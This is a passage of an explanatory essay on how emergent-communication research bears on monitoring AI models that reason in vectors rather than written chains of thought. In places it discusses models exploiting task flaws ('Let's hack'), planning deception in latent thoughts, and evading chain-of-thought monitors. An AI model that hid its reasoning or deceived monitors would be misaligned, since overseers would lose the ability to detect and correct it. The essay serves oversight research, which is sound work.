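# What emergent communication research predicts about monitoring AI models that reason in vectors

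## Invented languages and reasoning without words

Emergent communication is a field of artificial intelligence research in which neural networks learn to solve a task together using signals that mean nothing at the start. The networks, called agents, earn a reward when they succeed, and training adjusts them until their signals carry the information the task requires. Researchers then analyze the resulting code, called an emergent protocol, to find out what the signals refer to and how closely the code resembles a human language. In *Emergent Language*, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 publications and dated the field's surge to between 2016 and 2018, when reinforcement learning (training by reward) with several agents replaced hand-built simulations.

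Most reasoning models work through hard questions in writing, and their developers read that writing for signs of misconduct. A newer kind of model reasons in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of words. Nobody fixed the meaning of those numbers in advance, so developers can't read them the same way. Researchers have studied much the same problem in the agents' invented codes for about a decade.

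### The signalling game

Many of the agent experiments descend from a game that the philosopher David Lewis set out in his book *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how people can share a convention that they never agreed on. Language is an especially hard case because people would already need a language to agree on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) cites Bertrand Russell's remark that we can hardly imagine a parliament of speechless elders agreeing to call a cow a cow.

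Lewis's game has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender observes the state of the world and picks a signal from a fixed set. The receiver sees the signal but not the world, and picks an act. Each state has one right act, and both players gain if the receiver picks it. Lewis called a pair of habits, one for each player, a signalling system if it always leads to the right act. There are usually several such systems, and they work equally well. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) reports the philosopher Brian Skyrms's view that meaning enters when the players settle on one of them. The players may also settle on habits that aren't useful. If the sender gives the same signal in every state, the receiver can only guess, and neither player can do better by changing only their own habit.

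In the neural version, both players are networks and the state of the world is an object. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Mortensen, 2024) describes this as one of the field's simplest and most common set-ups. For example, the objects might be a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. If each message is two symbols long and each symbol is *a* or *b*, the sender has four messages to choose from.

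In each round, the sender receives the target, say the blue circle, as a list of numbers. Its network turns them into probabilities for the first symbol and then the second, and draws *b* and *a*. The receiver takes in *ba* and the four objects in random order, scores each object against the message and picks one. Before training, it picks correctly one time in four. Suppose it picks the red square, so neither agent gets a point. Some rounds later, the sender again sends *ba* for a blue circle, and this time the receiver happens to pick the blue circle, so both get a point. Training then makes the sender a little more likely to send *ba* for blue circles and the receiver a little more likely to pick a blue circle when it receives *ba*, which makes another success more likely.

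Chance partly determines where this process ends. There are 256 ways to assign one of the four messages to each of the four objects, and 24 of them give every object its own message. In eight of these, one position stands for colour and the other for shape, as a person would probably have designed it. In the other sixteen, one of the two symbols stands for neither. For example, it might be *b* for both the red circle and the blue square, and only the whole message identifies the object. All 24 earn the full reward, so training on it does not favour the eight over the sixteen.

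Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, played the game with photographs of 463 everyday things. The sender and the receiver saw the same two pictures, but only the sender knew which was the target. The sender could send one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. After 50,000 training games, the pairs succeeded 99 or 100 percent of the time in the basic version. A sender designed to compare the two pictures feature by feature used up to 58 of its 100 symbols, while a more generic design used two. Those two symbols roughly matched living and non-living things, but that division cannot explain the score, because two pictures drawn at random are often both living or both non-living. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that agents could succeed with two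 symbols by comparing something as shallow as the brightness of patches in the two pictures.

This is a discrimination game, in which the receiver picks the target from a set of candidates. The wrong candidates are called distractors. In the other main variant, the reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates and must rebuild the target from the message alone. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of emergent-language data, compares that receiver to the decoder of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then restores it. The choice of game affects how much information a message must carry. If the candidates are a blue circle and a red square, a signal for "blue" is enough, but a receiver that has to rebuild the blue circle also needs to know its shape. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) points out that the number and choice of distractors in a discrimination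 game are design decisions. These decisions help determine how detailed the code must be.

*Emergent Communication* (2022) splits the training objective of such games into two parts. One part measures whether each message refers to a single input, and the other measures whether the speaker and listener interpret messages the same way. A round can therefore fail because the message is ambiguous or because the listener misinterprets a precise message.

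### How the agents learn

Neural networks learn by making small changes to their weights. After each batch of examples, backpropagation works backwards from the error to compute a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. This requires every operation between the weights and the error to vary smoothly. Sampling a symbol is not smooth, because the sender emits either *a* or *b* and nothing in between, so backpropagation cannot carry the receiver's error back through the message to the sender.

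A common way around the obstacle is a policy gradient, usually the REINFORCE rule. The sender tries messages and makes the ones that paid off more probable. For a target $t$, a message $m$ and a reward $R$, the sender's weights $\phi$ move along

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(m)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(m \mid t)\big],$$

the average, over messages drawn by the sender, of the reward times the direction that makes the message more likely. In practice researchers subtract a running average from the reward, so that a failed round makes its message less likely. The weak point is noise. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, let the sender use a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols and messages of up to 14 symbols, which allows some 10<sup>56</sup> messages of full length. Any sample of these is tiny. Meanwhile the receiver is also learning, so a message that failed yesterday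 may succeed today.

Havrylov and Titov preferred relaxed sampling. Their version, the Gumbel-softmax, adds random noise to the symbols' log-probabilities, divides by a temperature and converts the result into a blend, such as nine parts *b* to one part *a*. At low temperatures the blend approaches a pure symbol. Because a blend varies smoothly, the gradient can pass through it. But a blend also carries more information than a symbol, and when they trained agents on blends and tested them on symbols, success fell by up to 20 percent. They fixed this with a "straight-through" trick, in which the receiver gets the pure symbol and only the backward calculation treats it as a blend. REINFORCE usually took about five times as many updates to converge, although it did better when messages were one symbol long.

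A continuous channel removes this obstacle. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents exchange real numbers with added noise during training. The receiver's error passes back through these numbers into the sender's network, so the sender gets a correction for each number, which is far more information than a bare "right" or "wrong". After training, the researchers reduced the messages to zeros and ones. Lazaridou and Baroni note that in designs like this, a vector connecting two networks is equivalent to one more layer in a larger network that contains them both. In their view, the system is genuinely multi-agent only if it has a discrete bottleneck.

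### Why developers read the chain of thought

A large language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that leaves the top of the stack at position $t$ is the last hidden state, $h_t$. Multiplying it by a matrix $W$ gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

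$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t).$$

The model picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom of the stack.

A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers, so reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Each written step becomes input for the next pass. In the standard design, later positions in the text can use what earlier positions computed at a given layer, but only at that layer or higher. The chosen token is all that returns from the top layer to the bottom.

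Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) based a case for oversight on this fact in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. Monitorability is the degree to which an overseer can identify relevant properties of a model's behaviour, such as misconduct, from what the overseer can observe. The group gives two reasons why a chain of thought may be monitorable. On hard tasks the model has to use it, because the network cannot carry out a long series of dependent steps any other way. On easier tasks the model may simply tend to think out loud. The second reason is weaker, since training could remove the tendency. Still, in experiments, models about to exploit a flaw in a task have written things like "Let's hack" in their chains, which an automated monitor can flag.

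The paper's central claim is that Transformers (the standard architecture) must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand it by default. The need for working memory comes from the network's architecture, while the chain of thought is readable because a model trained on human text tends to use words as humans do. Korbak and colleagues allow that a model could in principle give its tokens quite different meanings. Either part of the claim can therefore fail without the other. Heavy training on outcomes alone might weaken the tendency to use words as humans do, leaving text that no longer means what it appears to mean, and a new architecture could remove the need for text altogether.

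"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" describes the limits of monitoring a model's written reasoning. A chain of thought may contain only innocent reasoning while the rest is not written down, and some harmful acts may need little reasoning. The paper also lists threats to this kind of monitoring, including models that reason in a continuous space and "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts".

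### Leaving out the words

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built such a model in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, with one change to the loop above. In their method, Coconut, a special marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. The model then skips the matrix, the probabilities and the choice of a token, and feeds its last hidden state $h_t$ back into the bottom of the stack as the next input. A vector used this way is a latent thought, and reasoning whose intermediate steps are latent thoughts is latent reasoning. After a set number of latent thoughts, a second marker switches the model back to language, and it writes the answer.

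An ordinary model has not been trained to use its own hidden states as input, so Hao and colleagues introduce them in stages. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) illustrate the stages with a word problem in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku. How long does she take to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus? The written chain is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. The model first learns to write all three steps. In the next stage, two latent thoughts replace "10 × 3 = 30", and the model writes the other two steps and the answer. Then four latent thoughts replace the first two steps. In the last stage, six latent thoughts replace all three steps, and the model writes only the answer.

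Training penalises mistakes only in the text that remains. The first two vectors don't have to encode "10 × 3 = 30", or anything else a person would recognise, as long as they help the model get the rest right. Hao and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the model may find better representations than words, but an overseer has reason to consider it a drawback. The gradient runs from the written text back through all the latent thoughts, much as it ran from receiver to sender in Foerster and colleagues' experiments.

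Coconut's results are mixed. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it solved 34.1 percent of the grade-school problems in the GSM8k test, compared with 42.9 percent for a written chain and 16.5 percent for answering immediately. Without the staged training, Coconut solved only 14.4 percent, so the model did not find a useful private code from questions and answers alone; it needed human-readable steps. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a path through statements of the form "every X is a Y", Coconut beat the written chain by 97.0 to 77.5 percent. Hao and colleagues infer that one latent thought can hold several possible next steps, so that the model searches many paths in parallel. Two findings weaken that reading. In their own control runs, a version with blank pause tokens in place of the vectors scored 96.6 percent on the same puzzles, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe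 later found that models of this kind rarely needed any latent thoughts on ProsQA to reach their usual answer. GSM8k is better evidence that the vectors contribute to the answers, since the pause-token version solved only 24.1 percent of its problems.

In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) attributed Coconut's shortfall on arithmetic to its training stages, arguing that whatever the model forgets in one stage harms the next. They replaced the stages with distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher, and used a single model as both. As teacher, the model learns to write the chain and the answer. As student, it gets the same question, produces six latent thoughts, and then answers. Each latent thought passes through a small extra network before it goes back into the model. The training loss is a weighted sum of the errors in the teacher's text, the errors in the student's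 text, and the distance between their hidden states across all layers at the colon in "The answer is:". Shen and colleagues chose that token because a written chain shifts its hidden state, and a student that reproduces the shift gets the effect of the chain without writing it. They also removed the last step from the teacher's chain so that the teacher could not just copy the result from it.

CODI closed most of the gap between reasoning in vectors and reasoning in writing. With CODI, GPT-2 scored 43.7 percent on GSM8k, against 44.1 percent with a written chain. A larger model, with about a billion parameters, scored 55.6 percent against 61.6. Apart from the weights that teacher and student share, the written chain affects the student's training only at the colon just before the answer. The six latent thoughts have no training targets of their own.

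Recurrent depth is a different idea that often goes by the same name. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, do not send a vector on to the next position. They run some of the layers again at the same one. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors $e$. A core block $R$ of four layers then runs $r$ times, and each run takes in $e$ and the output of the run before:

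$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1,\dots,r,$$

where $s_0$ is random noise. Two closing layers convert the final state into probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, these eight layers do the work of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

Geiping and colleagues trained a model of 3.5 billion parameters in this way on 800 billion tokens. They varied the number of loops at random and needed no worked examples of reasoning. More loops improved scores on reasoning tests, and harder tests benefited from a larger number of loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop requires a full pass through the block, and that memory use also grows because standard implementations store a separate set of intermediate results for each loop.

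Coconut and CODI replace the written chain of thought that an overseer would read. A looped model still produces a token after its loops and can write a chain of thought, but it can do more work between tokens. In the terms of Korbak and colleagues, a task has to be harder before a looped model needs to think out loud. How much harder depends on the number of loops.

### From the agents' messages to private reasoning

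The word "neuralese" comes from the agent experiments. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) applied it to the real-valued vectors that trained agents send each other. In the paper's example, two cars that cannot see each other approach a crossing, exchange vectors and get across without colliding. An onlooker can see that the exchange works, but cannot tell from the vectors whether the cars are reporting their exact coordinates at every moment or only announcing when they enter and leave the crossing. Andreas and colleagues set out to translate the vectors into English.

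By 2026 the word "neuralese" had a second sense. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) uses it for reasoning that AI systems do "in their heads", in a form that people cannot reliably understand or monitor. A press report that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its Astra model prompted the article. OpenAI said Astra was not a neuralese model. The cars' vectors carried information about one agent's situation to another agent. In the newer sense, vectors pass from one step of a model's computation to a later one, and no second agent is needed.

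The concern has grown since the crossing example, in which the onlooker wanted to know which strategy the cars had found. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) describes a model that plans a deception entirely in latent thoughts while everything it writes looks harmless. Geiping and colleagues hope that latent reasoning will capture kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking and physical intuition. If it does, some of what an overseer would want to read may have no good translation into words.

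Many researchers have studied agents that invent codes to earn rewards. They know a good deal about how such codes are built, how they drift from human language, and how much an outsider can recover from them. Very few people have studied powerful models that reason in vectors. How much of the research on invented codes applies to a model passing vectors to itself, and what does it predict for the people overseeing one?

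## How far a model's inner vectors resemble messages between agents

Someone who expects latent reasoning to become unreadable can argue from the agent experiments like this:

1. A latent thought is a signal that training selects for its effect on the final result, like a message between agents.
2. Signals that training selects only for their effect tend to become unreadable.
3. Training selects latent thoughts only for their effect.
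4. So latent reasoning tends to become unreadable.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction. The comparison with messages draws on Andreas and colleagues, and the claim about unreadable codes draws on Lazaridou and Baroni, but neither group was writing about language models that reason in vectors. The word "only" matters a lot here, because the agents' codes are a poor guide to a signal that training also pushes to resemble human language.

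"Unreadable" also needs a definition, because nobody can read a list of a thousand numbers at sight. It has to mean that the contents stay hidden even from someone with good tools. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a workable test in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. If people understand a step in a model's reasoning, they should be able to answer questions about the reasoning from the information in that step.

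### One network or several agents

The comparison between latent thoughts and messages rests on simple algebra. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, built agents that exchange continuous vectors. In one test, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each pull one of five levers at the same time, and the reward grows with the number of different levers pulled. Each agent knows only its own ID number. After reinforcement learning, agents with a communication channel covered 94 percent of the levers on average, compared with 59 percent for agents without one.

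With just two agents, one step of the exchange looks like this:

$$h_1' = \sigma(Hh_1 + Ch_2), \qquad h_2' = \sigma(Hh_2 + Ch_1).$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the agents' internal states. The matrix $H$ carries an agent's own state forward, $C$ turns the other agent's state into an incoming message, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Stacking the two states gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} h_1' \\ h_2' \end{pmatrix} = \sigma\left(\begin{pmatrix} H & C \\ C & H \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} h_1 \\ h_2 \end{pmatrix}\right),$$

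which is one layer of an ordinary network with twice as many units. Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that, when all agents share one reward, it makes no difference whether we call them separate agents or "pieces of a larger model". Their basic design has new weights at each step. Reusing the same weights turns it into a recurrent network, which feeds its output back into itself, and Andreas and colleagues describe communicating agents in general as a single network of that kind.

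Latent reasoning has nearly the same form. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives it as

$$h_t = F(x, e_1,\dots,e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $F$ is the model and $g$ is CODI's small extra network (in Coconut, $g$ changes nothing). In both cases the output of one step becomes an input to the next, and training adjusts it through the error in what comes later.

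Many models consist of an encoder, which turns an input into a vector, and a decoder, which produces an output from that vector. Andreas and colleagues suggested treating any such model as a communication game between its two halves. Researchers could then ask what the vector would lead a listener to believe about the input, as they do with messages between agents.

This argument may apply too widely. By the same reasoning, every layer of a network sends messages to the next, and a latent thought is no more a message than any other vector inside an ordinary chatbot. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay that applies Andreas and colleagues' work to language models, more or less accepts this. It treats latent steps as parts of one extended pass through the model and predicts that they will be about as hard to translate as any vector from the middle of a network. If so, research on reading ordinary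 activations (the vectors inside a working network) is at least as relevant as research on communication between agents.

The algebra also suggests that latent thoughts may have more in common with agents' internal states than with their messages. A model passes a latent thought to itself, much as $H$ carries an agent's own state forward, whereas $C$ delivers messages to other agents. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues had agents steer cars through a junction, the cars' internal states varied widely, while their messages fell into distinct clusters, many of them close to zero. They suspect that the shared channel encouraged silence, because agents can't understand anything if everyone transmits at once. A latent reasoning model has no shared channel, so if their explanation is right, latent thoughts should be messier than the messages that researchers have studied. Researchers could test this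 with little effort by running the same decoder on the messages and internal states of one set of agents.

Some latent thoughts have no effect that training could select for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models on the same data to answer immediately, after a written chain of thought, or after latent thoughts. On two sets of logic puzzles, Coconut's latent thoughts brought no improvement over answering immediately, and CODI's changed the score by at most 0.4 percentage points. Such vectors may contain no message to read. On arithmetic, latent thoughts do contribute, and the comparison with messages is sound.

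### From useful to unreadable

Lazaridou and Baroni's survey supports the claim that useful signals tend to become unreadable. They report that agents often succeed with "very opaque codes", and they call it wishful thinking to expect a code to do more than solve the task. Their evidence comes mostly from agents that exchange discrete symbols and start without knowing any language.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about language models without relying on agents. They say that training on human text gives a model a "natural language prior", a tendency to use words as people do. A reasoning step should be readable if training directly pushed it to imitate human writing or look good to human readers, and pushed it only weakly towards anything else.

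They rank six kinds of intermediate step by this standard. The written chain of thought of a model without reasoning training comes first. A reasoning model's chain of thought is third, because reinforcement learning also rewards it for leading to right answers. Continuous thoughts are fifth, just above ordinary activations, but their position depends on training. Vectors that are the model's word vectors from pretraining would stay readable, while vectors trained solely to help with hard problems probably would not.

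This ranking is a judgement about incentives, not a measurement. The agent experiments add evidence of what networks do when training gives them no natural language prior. How relevant that evidence is to latent reasoning depends on how much of the prior latent reasoning retains.

### Written solutions in the training

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that latent vectors "are not directly supervised", which, taken alone, supports the claim that training selects them only for their effect. But that effect is unusual, because Coconut's vectors have to help predict the rest of a written solution and CODI's have to match the effect of a written solution. Both models had also trained on a great deal of human text before learning to reason in vectors, whereas the agents in most signalling games began with random weights and a reward.

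The third premise, as stated, is therefore false for current models. Training on written solutions should make their latent reasoning easier to read than agents' messages, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recover the expected solution from the vectors for 65 to 93 percent of correct arithmetic answers. Showing that this training is the cause would require comparing models that differ only in whether they had it, which is difficult at present because Coconut hardly works without it.

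Designers can also tie vectors to words more directly. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts a whole block of text and then revises it over many steps, passing both words and vectors from each step to the next. Each vector starts out as a blend of the vectors for individual tokens (words or parts of words), weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) cut every blend down to its eight most probable tokens and found no loss of performance. The model's longest stretch of hidden computation is 1.1 times as long as a comparable ordinary model's if we count these vectors as readable, and 28.6 times as long if we don't.

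This could change with new training methods. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (Özeren and Assenmacher, 2025) explores training by reward because existing methods for latent reasoning fall short on complex tasks such as mathematics. If that approach succeeds, training could come to select latent thoughts almost entirely for producing right answers. Engels and colleagues warn that extensive training of this kind might make a model's vectors much more opaque, even though DiffusionGemma's are fairly transparent.

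### Who reads the vectors, and what else they can see

In Lewis's game, two players have to settle on one convention. In a latent reasoning model, the same weights write and read each vector, so no second party has to learn the code. Some emergent communication research is close to this case, since Sukhbaatar and colleagues' agents also shared their weights, and Andreas and colleagues assumed that both players follow one policy. But adding parties can change the code. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a 2019 experiment by Graesser, Cho and Kiela in which a pair of agents could keep separate private codes, while adding a third agent was enough for a common code to emerge. People may not be able to read a common code, but a code with a single user can be as idiosyncratic as that user's weights allow, so the lack of a second party probably makes latent reasoning harder to read. A developer could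 test this by training a model whose latent thoughts a second, independently trained model must also use, and checking whether a decoder recovers more from them.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) provides part of what such a test needs, a method by which language models send each other their last hidden states. It contrasts this with emergent protocols, which depend on channels "learned from scratch and disconnected from internal reasoning". The contrast gives an overseer some reason for hope, because translating a latent thought would show part of the reasoning itself rather than only what one agent passed to another.

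Latent reasoning also differs from the games in what information the reader of a vector already has. The prompt $x$ appears in the formula for every latent step, so information can reach later steps without passing through the vector. In the lever game, agent 12 can learn that agent 340 is also playing only from a message. Some of Sukhbaatar and colleagues' agents kept access to their own original input, but not to other agents' inputs. A latent thought adds no new information of that kind, because everything in it follows from the prompt and the model's weights. It is useful because later steps can build on a result without working it out again.

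An overseer can usually read the prompt too, which helps, but a vector may leave out information that the model can still look up there. In the problem about Carmen's puzzles, a latent thought might hold the 30 minutes she spent on crosswords, while the 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each stay in the question until a later step looks them up. Dilgren and Wiegreffe allowed for this by running their search for solution steps both with and without the numbers in the question. On balance, the model's access to the prompt probably makes a single latent thought harder to interpret than a message that has to be complete. If models that cannot look back at the prompt during later steps produce vectors that are easier to decode, that would confirm this.

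### Small games and shared goals

Andreas and colleagues' translation method requires a list of the situations the sender might be in, with the probability of each. This was easy to provide in their games, where a situation was a pair of colours, a pair of bird pictures, or the positions and destinations of two cars. Nobody can draw up such a list for a language model halfway through an open-ended programming job, and this difference makes latent reasoning harder to read.

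Most tests on latent reasoning models have the same limitation, however. Each arithmetic problem that Dilgren and Wiegreffe used came with one to ten correct solution paths, so they knew what to look for. When they tried to extract and verify the reasoning without a known solution, they succeeded for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. Equal success on long tasks with no answer key would be much stronger evidence that latent thoughts are readable.

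The agents also had no reason to mislead anyone, because in the typical experiment they share a reward. *Reflections on Neuralese* argues that translation methods from such cooperative games will not catch a deceptive model. For example, when a user asks for secure code, one latent thought might mean "I'm going to faithfully implement this code" and another might be a plan to deceive the user. A translator that reconstructs the situation behind each vector would return the user's request in both cases.

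The objection holds if the situation includes only the prompt. If it also includes the model's intention, the two vectors have different translations, but finding them requires examples in which the intention is known. This is a serious requirement, and it makes latent reasoning harder to read than the messages of cooperative agents.

Even so, latent thoughts are not adversarial by nature. The steps of a model's reasoning share one training objective, so training doesn't reward one step for misleading the next. The overseer, who is outside that exchange, is the one who might be misled. If the overseer's reading of latent thoughts affects the reward, training directly favors thoughts that look innocent. A capable model might also work out that someone is monitoring it and plan around that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a suitable test, which Emmons and colleagues ran on written reasoning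 in 2025. Emmons and colleagues looked for prompts that would let a model evade a monitor while still solving a task that requires a chain of thought, and the models struggled to do it. Running the same test with a decoder of latent thoughts as the monitor would show how much difference deception makes.

### Natural language as a local optimum

Some researchers doubt that models will move far from human language. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a survey of the debate, credits James Chua with the view that natural language is a strong local optimum for models to think in. A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves, even if a very different solution would be better.

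The survey gives several reasons for models to reason in words rather than vectors. Training text contains many examples of people reasoning step by step in words, but there is no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors. Retraining a model that already thinks in words could cost more than it saves. Useful models also have to produce essays, emails and code, so a model that thought in alien concepts would have to translate them each time.

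The lack of training data and the cost of retraining suggest that companies will stay with written reasoning. The need to produce language is more relevant here, because it suggests that a model that does reason in vectors will keep using concepts close to human ones.

An experiment at Anthropic offers some evidence that models trained to communicate tend to keep using natural language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to turn an activation into text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text alone. This is in effect a reconstruction game between a sender and a receiver. Nothing in the reward explicitly required the text to be readable or true, so the pair could in principle have developed a private code. Instead, the messages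 read as plausible descriptions of what the model was processing, and they became more informative as training went on. Unlike the agents of 2016, which started from nothing, this pair started from a model already trained on English. But the channel in this experiment consisted of words, unlike a channel for latent thoughts, and longer training might have led to a different result.

The usual reply is that enough optimisation can push a model out of any local optimum. According to *13 Arguments*, AI companies until recently used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for later training, but the announcement of xAI's Grok 4 seemed to imply that the model used equal amounts for each. A model can also gain from leaving that optimum, since vectors can carry far more information than words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that reasoning training still shapes the written chain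 of thought less than pretraining does, but that significantly more reasoning training could change this.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI research that indirectly supports the same conclusion. It measured how well models reason without a written chain of thought and how far they can control what their chains contain. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase models' control over the chain. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as a result. But neither measurement shows that words are losing their ordinary meanings, so natural language could still be a local optimum even if this forecast is right.

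*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of transparency that developers can calculate before training from the architecture, the training recipe and the model's planned use. By design, ordinary reinforcement learning after pretraining does not affect it. This makes the measure convenient for comparing architectures, but it cannot detect a code that moves away from human language while the architecture stays the same. The paper recommends using it alongside direct measurements of monitorability.

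Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a direct test, which is to replace a reasoning step with a paraphrase that means the same to a person and see whether the model still gets the right answer. If its performance drops, the step probably contained information that people cannot see. For latent thoughts, this requires translating the vector into text and the paraphrase back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' pair of models does this for ordinary activations, and researchers might be able to train a similar pair on latent thoughts. Translation loses some information, so the fair comparison is with a vector translated into text and back without paraphrasing. Researchers could repeat the test while they train a latent reasoning model on outcomes alone. If paraphrasing lowers performance more as training continues, the model is moving away from human meanings, whereas a drop that stays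 small means that the model still relies on them.

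## What changes when a channel carries vectors instead of symbols

The main attraction of reasoning in vectors is capacity. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single out one token. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. If a vector really held as much information as 4,000 tokens, it could not be translated into a sentence.

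### How much of a vector is usable

The usable information is far smaller, because a difference between two vectors matters only if the network that reads them responds to it. Changing the last digit of one number produces a new bit pattern but rarely a new behaviour. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which compresses the outputs of software tools into vectors for AI agents, gives the capacity of $m$ vectors as

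$$C = m\, d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B,$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that effectively carry information and $B$ is the number of values that can be told apart in each. Suppose that 1,000 of the 4,096 coordinates are effective and that each has four distinguishable values. The vector then holds 2,000 bits, or 3 percent of its raw size. Even that assumes that the sender can produce every combination and that the reader can use it.

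Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a single vector can hold. They kept a language model's weights fixed and, for each text, adjusted one input vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens from books with at least 99 percent accuracy. Much of that came from the model's knowledge of English, so they also measured how far the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. The reduction was about 4,900 bits, or 7 percent of the vector's raw size. With random words, which the model cannot predict from context, the longest text it could reproduce was half as long, but the reduction was nearly the same, at about 4,500 bits.

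That is still almost 300 times what a token can carry, but a reasoning model's vectors may carry far less. Kuratov and colleagues searched for the best vector for each text separately. Networks that produce the vectors themselves, as a latent reasoning model does, typically compress text without loss by a factor of ten at most. A latent thought might therefore hold anything from a phrase to a page. An overseer with a good translator could handle either, as long as different contents produce clearly different vectors.

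### How noise separates signals

Foerster and colleagues' agents of 2016, which sent noisy real numbers during training and zeros and ones afterwards, show what can make signals separable. In their method, DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), a sender produces a real number $m$ for each bit, and during training the receiver gets

$$\hat m = \text{logistic}(m + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

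where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and the logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so noise does the most damage in the middle. With $\sigma = 2$, a typical disturbance shifts $m$ by 2 in either direction. If the sender sends $m = 0$, the receiver typically gets a value between 0.12 and 0.88, which is almost useless. If it sends $m = 6$, the receiver typically gets a value between 0.98 and 1.00. To communicate reliably, the sender has to move its signals towards the ends of the curve, and the gradient during training pushes them in that direction.

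Foerster and colleagues observed this in a game based on a riddle. Each day a warden puts one randomly chosen prisoner in a room with a light bulb, which the prisoner may switch on or off. The prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that all of them have visited the room. The bulb is their only means of communication. The agents' values for the bulb bunched around the centre without noise but split into two groups with it. The resulting code for three prisoners was simple enough to write down as a decision tree. After the second day, a visitor can tell from the bulb whether one or two prisoners have been in the room.

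The more noise a channel has, the fewer distinct signals it can carry. The usable part of the logistic curve is about 10 units wide, and Foerster and colleagues estimate that two signals need to be six standard deviations apart for a receiver to tell them apart reliably. With $\sigma = 2$, that is 12 units, which leaves room for little more than one signal at each end, or about one bit. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it is 3 units, so about four signals fit.

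Weak noise was enough only when the agents had no use for extra capacity. In another game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to work out the other's digit from one-bit messages. Noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ produced clean binary signals when the agents had time for four messages, which is enough to identify one of ten digits. Agents with time for only one message packed extra information into intermediate values, and their score fell to about 70 percent of its training level once the messages became binary. Stronger noise prevented the packing, even though it would have earned more reward in training.

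### Clusters without noise

Separate signals can also appear in a continuous channel without noise. In *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals* (Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2020), a sender received a set of objects, each described by five properties such as size and darkness, and an instruction such as "the largest" or "the darkest". There were ten instructions, one for the highest and one for the lowest value of each property. The sender's message was a pair of real numbers, and the receiver had to produce the right object. In half of the settings, the receiver saw different objects from the sender, so a description of the sender's target would not have helped.

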